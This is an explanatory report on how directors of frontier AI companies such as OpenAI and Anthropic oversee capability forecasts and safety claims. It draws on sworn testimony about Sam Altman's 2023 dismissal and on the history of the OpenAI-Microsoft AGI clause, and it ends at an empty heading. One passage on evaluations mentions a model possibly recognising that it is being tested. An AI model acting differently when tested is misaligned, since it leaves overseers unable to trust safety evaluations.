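# How the boards of frontier AI companies judge capability forecasts and safety claims

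## What a board does and how its understanding can be judged

A board of directors is the group of people who legally govern a company. Usually, shareholders own the company and elect the directors, who choose the chief executive and oversee the company's risks. The chief executive runs the company from day to day. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes how this works at startups funded by venture capital. Investors typically insist on board seats in return for their money, and through the board they hire and fire senior managers, approve budgets and pay, and have a say in large decisions such as a sale of the company.

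Directors of frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable AI models, also have the unusual job of overseeing claims about what future models will be able to do and whether current ones are safe. Most of these directors have never trained a model. The stakes could be high. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has warned that its technology could one day cure cancer or kill up to 8 billion people, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the company's governance plans. The mission of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at most intellectual work) benefits everyone.

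A board committee is a group of directors who take on a subject that needs more time than the full board can give it, such as the accounts, executive pay or safety. A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to act in someone else's interest. Under the law of Delaware, where Anthropic and many other American companies are incorporated, directors owe a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves before they decide, and a duty of loyalty, which requires them to put the company's interests ahead of their own. Loyalty includes a duty of oversight, under which directors must have some system that brings serious risks to their attention and must respond when it does. Delaware's courts seldom second-guess a decision that directors with no conflict of interest made in good faith and on reasonable information, so a lawsuit rarely establishes whether the decision was good.

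The goal directors must pursue depends on the company's legal form. In an ordinary company, they work for the stockholders' long-run financial interest and may look after other people only as far as doing so serves that interest. Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Meta are ordinary companies whose shares trade on a stock exchange. SpaceX, which develops AI models as well as rockets, joined them with a share sale in June 2026, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026).

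A public benefit corporation (PBC) also seeks profit, but its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document companies file before first selling shares to the public, gives that purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A PBC can list its shares like any other company. Anthropic (2026) priced its offering on 18 November and expected Nasdaq trading to begin the next day. But a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the board, so stockholders do not choose all the directors.

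A nonprofit has no owners. Its directors must serve its charitable purpose, and a state attorney general can sue them if they abandon it. At OpenAI, a nonprofit controls a PBC. Under the October 2025 arrangement described in OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation held 26% of the operating company, OpenAI Group PBC. That was slightly less than Microsoft's stake, but the Foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can replace them at any time.

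### Why directors depend on management

None of these forms gives a director any information. Most directors work part-time and many sit on several boards, while managers set the agenda, write the papers and choose who presents. The result is an information asymmetry between the board and the people it oversees. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Boards Need to Step Up on AI*, a post by four people who advise companies or teach management, describes an extreme case in which the board leaves AI to the chief technology officer and gets a "sanitized two-page update once a quarter".

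The gap in knowledge between outside directors and executives is probably wider at an AI developer than at most companies, because few people besides the developer's own staff and invited testers can examine a model before release. Outside directors are independent enough to doubt the chief executive but have little first-hand knowledge, and the executives on the board who do have it are often the people making the claims.

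### Four things that go by the name of risk

Much of what directors receive arrives under the heading of "risk", and the word covers quite different kinds of statement.

If the head of research tells the board that there is a 50% chance that an AI system will be able to do most of the company's research without help by the end of 2028, that is a capability forecast. Such a forecast gives a date or a probability for what AI systems will be able to do. To question it, a director needs to know what "most" means, who would decide whether it had happened, and which trend the forecaster extrapolated. The forecaster's record matters more than any of these. It has to cover many forecasts, because a single outcome cannot show that a 50% forecast was wrong. If the forecaster gave 50% odds on twenty separate questions, about ten of the forecasts should come true. If seventeen do, the forecaster has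 been underestimating the pace of progress.

An evaluation result measures a model that already exists. Suppose a model fails all forty of its attempts to break into a practice network. If the attempts are independent, its true success rate could still be as high as about 7% at 95% confidence, since 0.93 multiplied by itself forty times is roughly 0.05. The result also holds only for the tools, time and instructions that the testers supplied, and a more patient attacker might get better results from the same model. A director would want to know these limits, and whether the model showed signs of recognising that it was being tested.

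A capability threshold is the level of a dangerous ability at which a company's safety framework requires stronger protection or a halt. The framework is the company's published policy linking measured capabilities to required safeguards. One threshold could be the ability to give someone with basic training in biology substantial help in making a known pathogen. The company sets the threshold itself, and it is a decision about future models rather than a finding about a current one. The useful questions are therefore why the people who wrote it chose that level, who can change it, what evidence they would accept that a model had reached it, and whether the safeguards it requires exist yet.

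A safety claim is a statement by management that a model, process or safeguard keeps a stated risk at an acceptable level, such as "With our filters on, this model is safe to release." It relies on evaluation results and thresholds, often on a forecast too, and on a judgement about what is acceptable. A director needs to know which harms the claim covers, who attacked the filters and how hard they tried, and which assumption would invalidate the claim if it were false.

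A test result can easily become a claim about risk before it reaches the board. Forty failed break-ins are reported as "below the threshold", then summarised on a slide as "low risk", and the slide omits that the true success rate could still be as high as 7%.

### The four tests

We can compare boards by asking whether directors were informed, could judge the information, could check it, and acted on it.

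Directors were informed if they received the relevant facts, including unwelcome ones, before they had to decide. Finding out afterwards or from the newspapers does not count, and neither does receiving a summary that left out the result that mattered.

A board's ability to judge forecasts and safety claims is harder to establish. A machine-learning professor on the board is indirect evidence at best. Better evidence is a director, or an adviser who works for the board and not for management, asking the sort of question set out above and getting an answer that could have changed the decision. A board that can only refer every technical question back to the chief executive lacks this ability. Directors do not have to agree about when powerful AI will arrive, since people who are able to judge a forecast can still disagree about it.

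To check a claim, a board needs a way to get the facts that doesn't depend on the executives who made it. This might be an internal audit team that reports to the board, outside testers with real access to the model, or employees who can approach directors without asking permission. The board also has to use it. CLS Blue Sky Blog quotes Nora Denzel, the lead independent director of the chipmaker AMD, who calls it "vibe governance" when a company has the policy, the framework and the training but nobody has asked for evidence that they work.

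Action can mean a delay, a condition on release, a demand for more testing or the dismissal of an executive. A decision to go ahead can also be acceptable if the directors weighed the warning and had reasons. A board fails if it receives a warning and does not respond. A board is harder to judge when it acts but cannot make its decision last. OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and did so on 17 November 2023. Nearly 670 of some 700 employees then threatened to leave, as Fan and Nguyen recount, and he was back in the job on 22 November.

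Sometimes no evidence bears on a test at all. The right verdict then is "unknown", which is different from a fail.

### Evidence from closed boardrooms

Boards keep their minutes private, so most judgments of a board's understanding rest on other evidence. Sworn testimony is the best of this evidence, because a witness who lies risks prosecution and opposing lawyers can challenge weak points in the account. But testimony exists only where someone has started a case or an inquiry, and it covers only what the questioners chose to ask, often years after the event.

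Companies and their directors can face liability for material misstatements in securities filings, which makes filings dependable on hard facts such as who votes for whom. However, the cover of Anthropic's filing carries the standard notice that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator, has not judged its accuracy. The tone of a filing is less dependable than its facts, because lawyers lengthen the risk section to ward off lawsuits, while the company has a reason to play down risks when it is trying to sell shares. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks that the wish to sell shares prevailed and that Anthropic is "downplaying the danger quite a lot". He also thinks the company undersells its willingness to pay for safety.

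A company's published policies are good evidence of what it promised on a given date but weak evidence of what it did, and the company can usually change them. Agreements with regulators are harder to change. The OpenAI Foundation, for example, refers to commitments it made in connection with year-long reviews by the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Such commitments establish what directors must do, but showing that they did it requires another source.

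Directors' statements are first-hand, but most come from announcements written to make a company look good. When Chris Liddell joined Anthropic's board, he said in the company's announcement that "the governance of transformative technologies matters as much as the technologies themselves". That gives an outsider no evidence of what he can judge. A statement deserves more weight when making it could harm the speaker. One example is OpenAI's public explanation in 2023 that Altman was "not consistently candid" with the board, although OpenAI gave no instances of this.

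Press reports are often the only source for what people said in board meetings. Reporters rely on participants who have sides to defend and usually stay anonymous. According to Fan and Nguyen, the familiar account of the 2023 dispute as a conflict between commercial ambition and nonprofit mission goes back to "one source". Such an account becomes much more credible if testimony or a filing later supports it.

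### Who sits on the boards

A post on CLS Blue Sky Blog collects survey figures on how well directors in general understand AI. By its account, two-thirds of directors in a 2025 survey by the accounting firm EY said that their boards did not know enough about AI. The National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD) found in 2025 that 27% of boards had written AI governance into committee charters. The consultancy Protiviti, with BoardProspects, found in 2026 that 26% discuss AI at every meeting. The Conference Board, a business research group, reported in 2026 that 23% of directors call themselves fluent in AI, and that the share of large listed companies disclosing AI as a material risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 83% in 2025. Some of the post's authors are paid to advise boards on AI, so they stand to gain if directors seem to know little about it.

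Even if these survey figures are accurate, they are little use for judging the boards of AI developers. Nearly all the directors in such surveys govern companies that buy AI, and half a dozen developers would be too few to affect the results. A director who feels fluent in AI may only be able to follow a plan to use it in customer service, which would not help her decide whether forty failed break-ins are enough to support a safety claim. Discussing AI at every meeting is also weak evidence of understanding when AI is all the company sells.

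Directors' names and careers are more informative, above all at OpenAI and Anthropic, where AI is the whole business. OpenAI names eight directors of its Foundation, which has since added the bank executives David Vélez and Robin Vince, and then Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Anthropic listed seven directors in April 2026. The last column of the table counts only directors who have done AI research themselves. The count is based on the companies' announcements and on the occupations given by the news site The Information for OpenAI's directors and by its reporter Stephanie Palazzolo for Anthropic's.

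| Company | Directors | Safety committee of the board | Directors who have done AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | On both the Foundation's and the company's board: Bret Taylor (chair), Sam Altman (chief executive), Adam D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi, Nicole Seligman, David Vélez, Robin Vince. On the Foundation's board only: Zico Kolter, Paul Christiano | Safety and Security Committee: Kolter (chair), Christiano, D'Angelo, Nakasone | 2 of 11 (Kolter, Christiano) |
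| Anthropic | Daniela Amodei (chair and president), Dario Amodei (chief executive), Reed Hastings (lead independent director), Jay Kreps, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan, Yasmin Razavi | Safety and risk committee: Narasimhan, Liddell | 1 of 7 (Dario Amodei) |

A looser count that included people who have run software companies would add at least Altman, Taylor and D'Angelo at OpenAI and Kreps at Anthropic.

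OpenAI's two researchers have no vote on the board of the company that builds and sells the models. They attend as observers and have influence through the Foundation and its safety committee, which can require fixes or delays before a model is released, according to Inside Philanthropy. Anthropic's one researcher is its chief executive, a former vice president of research at OpenAI, according to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025). The other directors are there to oversee his forecasts and safety claims.

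The count leaves out some relevant experience. Narasimhan runs the drug company Novartis and has presumably had long practice weighing safety data that other people produced. Nakasone led the National Security Agency and can probably question a hacking evaluation better than many machine-learning professors. Neither career is much preparation for judging how soon AI systems might do most research unaided, and Anthropic's outside directors include no AI researcher whom the others could ask about it.

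## What OpenAI's board was told in 2022 and 2023

A lawsuit has probably made Altman's dismissal the subject of more sworn testimony than any other episode in the oversight of a frontier AI company. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and now owns a competitor, sued in 2024 and accused Altman and others of betraying the nonprofit mission. OpenAI answered that Musk had quit after the other founders refused to give him control. Parts of several depositions (sworn interviews recorded before a trial) became public in January 2026, and *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) printed long extracts. A jury trial began in Oakland that April.

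The lawyers on both sides had an interest in how Altman's dismissal looked. Musk's lawyers used Altman's cross-examination to attack his credibility, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). OpenAI's lawyers had reason to make the directors who dismissed him look careless.

The board of OpenAI's nonprofit then controlled the whole company. Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever sat on the board and also ran OpenAI, so when witnesses say that "the board" did not know something, they generally mean the outside directors. The three who matter most are AI policy researcher Helen Toner, technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora.

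### The launch of ChatGPT

In the summer of 2022, the board saw a demonstration of GPT-4, months before the public did. Toner testified, in extracts that Heath printed, that D'Angelo became a more engaged director afterwards because the technology seemed to be advancing. The outside directors therefore had some idea of what OpenAI could build, but knew less about what it was going to release.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," Toner said on a podcast in May 2024 (Fortune, 2024). She gave the same account under oath in a deposition that the jury watched in 2026. According to The Verge's coverage of the trial, she found out from screenshots and was not surprised (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). She said she was used to a board that was not "very informed about things".

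Shivon Zilis, also a director at the time, testified that the entire board had voiced "extreme concern" about a launch "without any semblance of board communication". It was the first concern she raised internally about Altman. Zilis is not a neutral witness, because she works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, as Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* pointed out. But her account agrees with that of Toner, who has no such tie.

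OpenAI's later leadership has disputed the importance of the launch more than the facts. Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers, who joined the board when Altman returned, replied in 2024 that ChatGPT was a research project built on a model that had been available for more than eight months. They have a fair point about capability, since the chat window let determined users do little that they could not already do. But their reply does not answer Toner's complaint, because ChatGPT gave a far larger public access to the model, and directors who learn of a launch from Twitter cannot ask beforehand whether anyone has planned for misuse.

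### GPT-4's new features and the test in India

OpenAI and its largest investor, Microsoft, had a joint deployment safety board (DSB), separate from the board of directors, to review models and features before release. Even when the DSB had actually given its approval, that approval was only a modest assurance of safety. Toner testified that making AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry", that there is no clear-cut way to test them for safety, and that the DSB's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time.

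Late in 2022 the directors were considering three enhancements to GPT-4. Under oath, McCauley agreed in a few words when a lawyer asked whether Altman had said the DSB had approved all three, and whether that statement was a factor in his dismissal. Keach Hagey of *The Wall Street Journal* published a fuller reconstruction in March 2025, in which Toner asked for proof and found that the DSB had approved only one.

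The sources for Hagey's article are mostly anonymous, but it can be partly checked against the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. In October 2025 an OpenAI lawyer, Sarah Eddy, read passages from the article to Sutskever, who said he had not spoken to Hagey. He confirmed that he had been waiting for a moment when the board might replace Altman, and corrected the claim that he had expected employees to cheer. The article therefore seems broadly reliable about him, if a little overdramatic, but nobody asked him about the three enhancements.

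Around the same time, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the DSB's review. McCauley confirmed under oath that Altman's failure to disclose this was another factor in his dismissal. According to Hagey, the outside directors found out only when an OpenAI employee stopped one of them on his way out of a long board meeting. Microsoft at first denied using GPT-4 in India, but in 2024 it conceded that it had tried an early version there before the DSB reviewed it.

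That concession settles whether the review came first, but not what Altman knew at the time. If he knew, he kept a breach of the company's main safety procedure from the people who were supposed to oversee it. If he didn't, the procedure was so loose that a partner could skip it without the chief executive noticing, and the directors would have wanted to know that too.

### Whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a safety review

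In 2023 OpenAI was preparing GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the deployment safety board (DSB), and that his statement was false (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). Hagey wrote that Murati had checked with the company's top lawyer, Jason Kwon, who denied having said it.

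This is the only one of the four matters on which the public can now trace documents that reached the outside directors. Sutskever's memo to them included screenshots from Murati, under a heading that accused Altman of lying to her about Kwon's opinion. When asked whether Altman had misrepresented the legal department's view, McCauley replied that "we saw screenshots to that effect".

Eddy's questioning showed that Sutskever had little first-hand knowledge. "I got this information from Mira, and I believed it," he said. He had not spoken to Kwon, did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB, and admitted that he had not really known whether Altman supported or opposed a review.

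Murati, Sutskever and McCauley have all given sworn evidence against Altman on this point, but Sutskever's and McCauley's evidence comes from Murati. Her testimony is direct and strong evidence of what Altman told her. Sutskever's and McCauley's testimony adds nothing on whether OpenAI released the model without review.

### How the directors lost trust

McCauley confirmed six factors behind the dismissal, including the four described above and Altman's slowness in adding an AI safety expert to the board. The candidates included Dan Hendrycks, Jacob Steinhardt, Ajeya Cotra and Paul Christiano, whom the OpenAI Foundation has since appointed. Toner testified that Altman generally proposed people with a commercial startup background instead and contributed to a deadlock.

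The sixth factor was a dispute over a paper Toner published in October 2023, which implicitly criticised OpenAI's approach to safety. Sutskever remembered the paper as praising Anthropic and thought it close to "obviously inappropriate" for a sitting director to publish. Altman then told another director that McCauley wanted Toner off the board, which McCauley said was untrue. She also testified that Altman was not forthcoming enough for OpenAI's unusual structure to work, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

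Other incidents had already made the outside directors wary. After some investors asked D'Angelo at a dinner about OpenAI's startup fund, he emailed the board to find out how it worked. The directors learned from the replies that Altman owned the fund, although he was supposedly an independent director with no financial interest in OpenAI. In April 2023 Altman proposed that D'Angelo leave the board over a conflict of interest. Toner thought the conflict fell well short of the standard the directors had agreed on, and suspected that Altman wanted to remove a director who had started to govern more actively. By her account, the outside directors got much of their important information by luck, from Twitter or a dinner guest.

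In the autumn of 2023 Sutskever went to the outside directors with his own concerns. He testified that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, but had not thought it feasible until several directors left and the majority was no longer "obviously friendly with Sam". One of the outside directors, most likely D'Angelo, asked him whether he had screenshots. In response, Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo that opened by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. He sent it by a form of disappearing email because he feared a leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions about him, he would "find a way to make them disappear". Sutskever also wrote a separate memo about Brockman.

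Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. Under Eddy's questioning, Sutskever said he had not spoken to several people named in the memo, including Kwon, Brad Lightcap, who was another senior executive, and Diane Yoon, who had sat in on meetings between Murati and Altman. He had also repeated a story that Brockman had essentially been fired from his previous company, but had not asked Brockman about it. "It didn't occur to me," he said. The memo suggested that the directors might talk to two other colleagues, Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, but Sutskever did not recall discussing this with the directors. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

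Sutskever's admissions are believable partly because they embarrass him. When he testified, he still had a financial interest in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his legal fees, which might have inclined him to be hard on the old board. But he stood by the memo's central charge as his view at the time, and did not say that any fact he had learned since had changed that view.

Much of what Murati complained about was ordinary bad management. She testified that Altman undermined her, took too long to make decisions and told people what they wanted to hear. In court, Musk's lawyer cited seven former OpenAI officials who had called Altman untrustworthy, according to DW, and one former director spoke of a "toxic culture of lying". Seven is a lot, but the count came from a hostile lawyer, and at least some of the seven had relied on one another's information.

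### The removal and the return

Toner, McCauley, D'Angelo and Sutskever voted Altman out on Friday 17 November 2023 and removed Brockman from the board. Sutskever had not expected the staff to "feel strongly either way". Within days nearly all of them had threatened to leave, and Microsoft had offered them jobs.

Sutskever testified that on the Saturday or Sunday the directors discussed a proposal for OpenAI to merge with Anthropic, whose leaders would take over. He did not know which side had approached the other first. He opposed the merger and remembered the other directors as "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all. The talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. This account is one participant's recollection, two years later, of calls he disliked.

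At another meeting, the executives warned the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with the mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that it would be consistent. In principle she was right, since the board's duty was to a charitable purpose, not the company's survival. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree with her, but his answer that week was "definitely 'No'". He changed sides because he thought OpenAI would be destroyed.

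Murati, the main source of the directors' evidence, also changed sides, or had never fully supported them. The board made her interim chief executive, but she wanted Altman back. Fortune (2026) reported from the trial that when he texted to ask how things were going, she answered "Sam this is very bad". She testified that the company was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that the directors had "not followed a process that could be trusted".

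When Altman returned five days after the vote, only D'Angelo kept his seat out of the four directors who had voted against him.

### The WilmerHale review

A special committee of the new board, made up of Taylor and Summers, hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings but not the full report. WilmerHale found that the old board dismissed Altman because of a breakdown of trust, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or its statements to investors, customers or business partners. It also found that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

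When Toner made her accusations on the podcast two months later, Taylor, by then the chair, replied that he was disappointed she "continues to revisit these issues". He cited the review's conclusion that the decision had not been based on concerns about product safety.

Taylor's reply and Toner's account can both be true, although they seem to conflict. Toner told the podcast, and later the court, that Altman's dishonesty had made oversight impossible. She did not claim that the board had found a particular model to be dangerous. If a chief executive gives directors false assurances about safety reviews, they can lose trust in him without concluding that a product is unsafe. Most of the factors that McCauley confirmed were reasons to distrust Altman rather than findings about a product. WilmerHale's finding is narrower than it looks, and Taylor's reply did not answer the accusation that Altman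 had lied.

The finding is difficult to weigh without the evidence behind it. Sutskever testified that WilmerHale had interviewed him, that he knew of no reason to doubt Taylor's or Summers's independence, and that he had been too far removed to assess the investigation. McCauley did have doubts. Altman had earlier proposed Taylor as a director, and she recalled Taylor himself raising his long acquaintance with Altman as a possible conflict. Zilis complained that the public never learned what had really happened. Publishing the report with employees' names removed could have settled whether Altman misstated the DSB's approvals.

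### The four tests

The outside directors were not properly informed. They were not told about the launch of ChatGPT or the Indian test, and they seem to have received a false assurance about the GPT-4 enhancements. Half the directors in November 2023 were executives, and at least one other director knew much of what Toner and McCauley did not.

There is little evidence about whether the directors could judge what they were told, and much of it concerns procedure. They didn't need a degree in machine learning to see that "the DSB approved all three" was false if the DSB had approved only one, and asking for proof was the right response. We don't know whether the same directors could have judged a forecast of GPT-5's abilities or a claim that GPT-4's filters were adequate. They evidently wanted more expertise, since they tried for months to recruit it. Sutskever had plenty, but he was also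 one of the managers they were overseeing.

The directors checked small matters well but the largest one poorly. Toner, by asking for proof, and D'Angelo, by emailing about the startup fund, both uncovered facts that management had not volunteered. Before the dismissal, the directors had a memo full of second-hand claims and a list of people who could confirm or deny them, but Sutskever knew of no effort to ask those people. The need for secrecy partly explains this, because any of them might have warned Altman. An internal audit team that reported directly to the board could have routinely asked Kwon about GPT-4 Turbo.

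Dismissing Altman was a very large step for the directors to take on unverified evidence. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience "in board matters". The directors had shown earlier that they could stop Altman on a particular point. He dropped a plan to give several hundred thousand dollars to the campaign of Will Hurd, a politician whom he expected to rejoin the board, after Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo objected. They could have addressed the safety problem more directly by ordering the DSB to send its decisions straight to them, or by ordering that no model be released without written notice to them. Hundreds of employees would hardly have resigned over such an order. If Altman had then broken it, the directors could have shown the staff a clear reason for dismissing him.

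### Two readings of the board's defeat

Legal scholars have drawn nearly opposite lessons from the episode. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter published by the Harvard Law Review in 2025, argues that boards like OpenAI's will yield to commercial pressure. The term "amoral drift" comes from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who used it to describe how listed companies tend to shed their social commitments because directors fear takeovers and think they must maximise profit. OpenAI had guarded against pressure from shareholders, but it had also given equity to employees and to Microsoft, which supplied its computing power, and it could not operate without either. The chapter calls such groups "superstakeholders" because they want profit, as shareholders do, but unlike most shareholders can cripple the company by leaving.

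OpenAI's staff had an obvious financial reason to want Altman back, because during the crisis outside investors were withdrawing from employee share sales and considering writing the equity down to zero. When Microsoft was preparing to hire most of the staff, Lightcap estimated that paying for their equity would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's vested shares included. An employee share sale in February 2024 valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before.

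The chapter presents its account of that week as speculation, and the testimony released since supports only part of it. Employees and Microsoft plainly had the power to reverse the board's decision, but it is less clear that they used it for the sake of profit. Sutskever held about $4 billion in vested shares when he voted to remove Altman, and he testified that he was not worried about losing his equity. Murati objected to how the directors had handled the removal. A researcher who signed the employees' petition may have been protecting her shares, her colleagues or her work, and we can't tell which from her signature. "Drift" is also an odd word for a collapse that took five days. It better describes the months before, when, by Toner's account, Altman kept proposing commercial candidates for the board and the safety experts never joined.

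The contrary reading is that directors charged with protecting a mission may do too much. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026), by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School, examines directors who can override investors and choose their own successors. Fried and Reiter found only one earlier case, the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed that independent directors could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In July 2021 those directors announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract, because they thought sales there conflicted with the mission. The decision hurt investors, leading to boycotts, lawsuits and the loss of billions in market value. It also guaranteed the sales the directors objected to, because Unilever responded by overriding them and giving the licensee what it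 needed to sell the ice cream in perpetuity.

Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI. The directors apparently acted partly for safety reasons, nearly wiped out the investors, and then lost their seats. Fried and Reiter count Murati and Sutskever among the "reportedly most safety-oriented researchers", who eventually left to found competitors, and conclude that OpenAI "may well have been rendered less safe". They attribute the danger to the directors' insulation, since people who answer to no investor and gain nothing from the company's success have little to restrain them from making a serious mistake.

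The testimony confirms that the directors misjudged the staff's loyalty, relied on claims that nobody had checked and had no workable plan for the following week. It is doubtful that insulation from investors caused these mistakes. Directors elected by investors would have received the same memo, and Sutskever, who had billions at stake, misread the staff too. The claim about safety has even less support. When asked why he left in 2024, Sutskever said that he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company, and he did not mention the dismissal. Nobody has compared OpenAI's safety practices before and after November 2023 in a way that isolates the dismissal's effect.

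Fried and Reiter prefer an arrangement like Anthropic's, under which a large enough majority of stockholders can dismiss the guardians, and they expect that power to deter rash decisions. OpenAI's investors had no such power in 2023, but the directors were still gone within a week because the employees and Microsoft could threaten to leave. A formal power of dismissal might have made the directors consider how much support they had before they voted, but it would not have helped them find out whether the DSB had reviewed GPT-4 Turbo.

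## OpenAI's power to declare that it has built AGI

The directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 also had the power to decide that OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Microsoft would then have no right to use. No other AI company's board is known to have an equivalent power.

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In November 2023, days before the dismissal, VentureBeat reported that, according to a page on OpenAI's website, the nonprofit's six directors would decide when the company had attained AGI. Under the terms described on that page, Microsoft's intellectual property (IP) licences and other commercial rights covered only pre-AGI technology.

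Anthony Casey, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told VentureBeat that it was unusual for a board to decide something so specific, but that he saw no legal obstacle. He warned of a possible "big dispute", because the nonprofit's mission could conflict directly with Microsoft's interest in profit.

Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft could have been neutral about whether OpenAI had built AGI. A declaration would have freed OpenAI from sharing its best technology, while Microsoft stood to gain from every year without one. The technology commentator M.G. Siegler called the board's role "a huge conflict of interest". Suzy Fulton, a lawyer who advises startups, told VentureBeat that most of the directors were supposed to have no equity in OpenAI, which was a partial safeguard.

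### A definition without a test

The charter doesn't specify a test, a date, or what would count as evidence of AGI, so the directors would have had to decide these themselves.

Whether a system outperforms people at "most" work, as OpenAI's definition of AGI requires, depends on which work is counted. A system might do better than people at 70% of desk work, measured by wages, but be unable to do physical work. If desk work earns 60% of all wages, the system outperforms people at 42% of paid work (0.7 × 0.6). A director who thinks the definition covers only desk work would conclude that OpenAI has built AGI, while one who also counts plumbing and nursing would conclude that it hasn't.

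"Outperform" could mean doing better than a typical worker or better than the best one. The charter also doesn't mention cost, so it is unclear whether a system that did a lawyer's job better but cost ten times as much would qualify. The standard also changes over time, because work that a machine does cheaply tends to lose its economic value and people turn to work that the machine does badly. A system might therefore outperform humans at most of the work people were paid for in 2018, but not at most of the work they are paid for when the directors vote.

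The capability thresholds in a safety framework are usually narrow enough for testers to try to measure. But nobody can test a model on most of the economy, so testers would have to choose a sample of tasks, and that choice would largely determine the result.

### The $100 billion version

OpenAI and Microsoft seem to have wanted a firmer definition of AGI than the charter's. In December 2024 The Information reported on an undisclosed agreement they had made in 2023. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, the agreement kept a version of the charter's wording and added that the systems must generate returns of about $100 billion or more for early investors. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes The Information's slightly different description, in which the systems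 need only "have the ability to generate" the maximum profits that those investors could claim.

Accountants can check a profit figure, so directors can judge it more easily than a claim about most of the economy. But if the test was the ability to generate profits, the directors would still have needed to forecast prices, competition and computing costs. OpenAI was losing money at the time and did not expect a profitable year until 2029.

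Profit is also a poor measure of capability. A company could conceivably make $100 billion from advertising around a chatbot that outperforms few professionals, while a system that outperforms nearly everyone might make much less if three rivals sold equally good ones. The $100 billion threshold makes more sense as protection for investors, since Microsoft would keep its rights until OpenAI could pay it in full. If the profit condition applied in addition to the charter's definition, as The Decoder describes, it made AGI harder to declare without clarifying what "most economically valuable work" means.

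### The expert panel and the end of the clause

The clause gave OpenAI leverage even without a declaration of AGI. In June 2025 The Decoder relayed a report that Microsoft was withholding approval of OpenAI's restructuring because it wanted the clause removed. While the companies negotiated, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Altman and other executives thought they were close to being able to declare AGI, according to a summary by OODA Loop. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, doubted that such a milestone was possible. It is not known whether the executives had told the outside directors their view.

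The companies settled in October. OpenAI (2025) and Microsoft (2025) announced in nearly identical statements that OpenAI would keep the power to declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. The new terms also made the declaration less important, because Microsoft's licence to models and products would run through 2032 and include models built after AGI.

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a joint statement confirming that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it has been achieved had not changed. Two months later, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft announced an amended agreement without mentioning AGI or the panel.

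| Microsoft's right | Terms announced in October 2025 | Terms announced in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licence to models and products | Exclusive until AGI; continues through 2032 and includes later models | Non-exclusive, through 2032 |
| Licence to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |
| Exclusive cloud hosting of the interface through which developers use OpenAI's models | Until AGI | Ended; OpenAI may use any cloud provider, though its products normally ship first on Microsoft's |
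| Share of OpenAI's revenue | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" |

Willison, The Decoder and Directions on Microsoft (2026) concluded that the AGI clause was gone. They are probably right, at least about exclusivity and the revenue share. But neither OpenAI nor Microsoft explicitly announced the end of the clause, and their announcement didn't mention the research licence, which had depended on the panel's verdict. OpenAI no longer states on its structure page that the board decides when the company has attained AGI.

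### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

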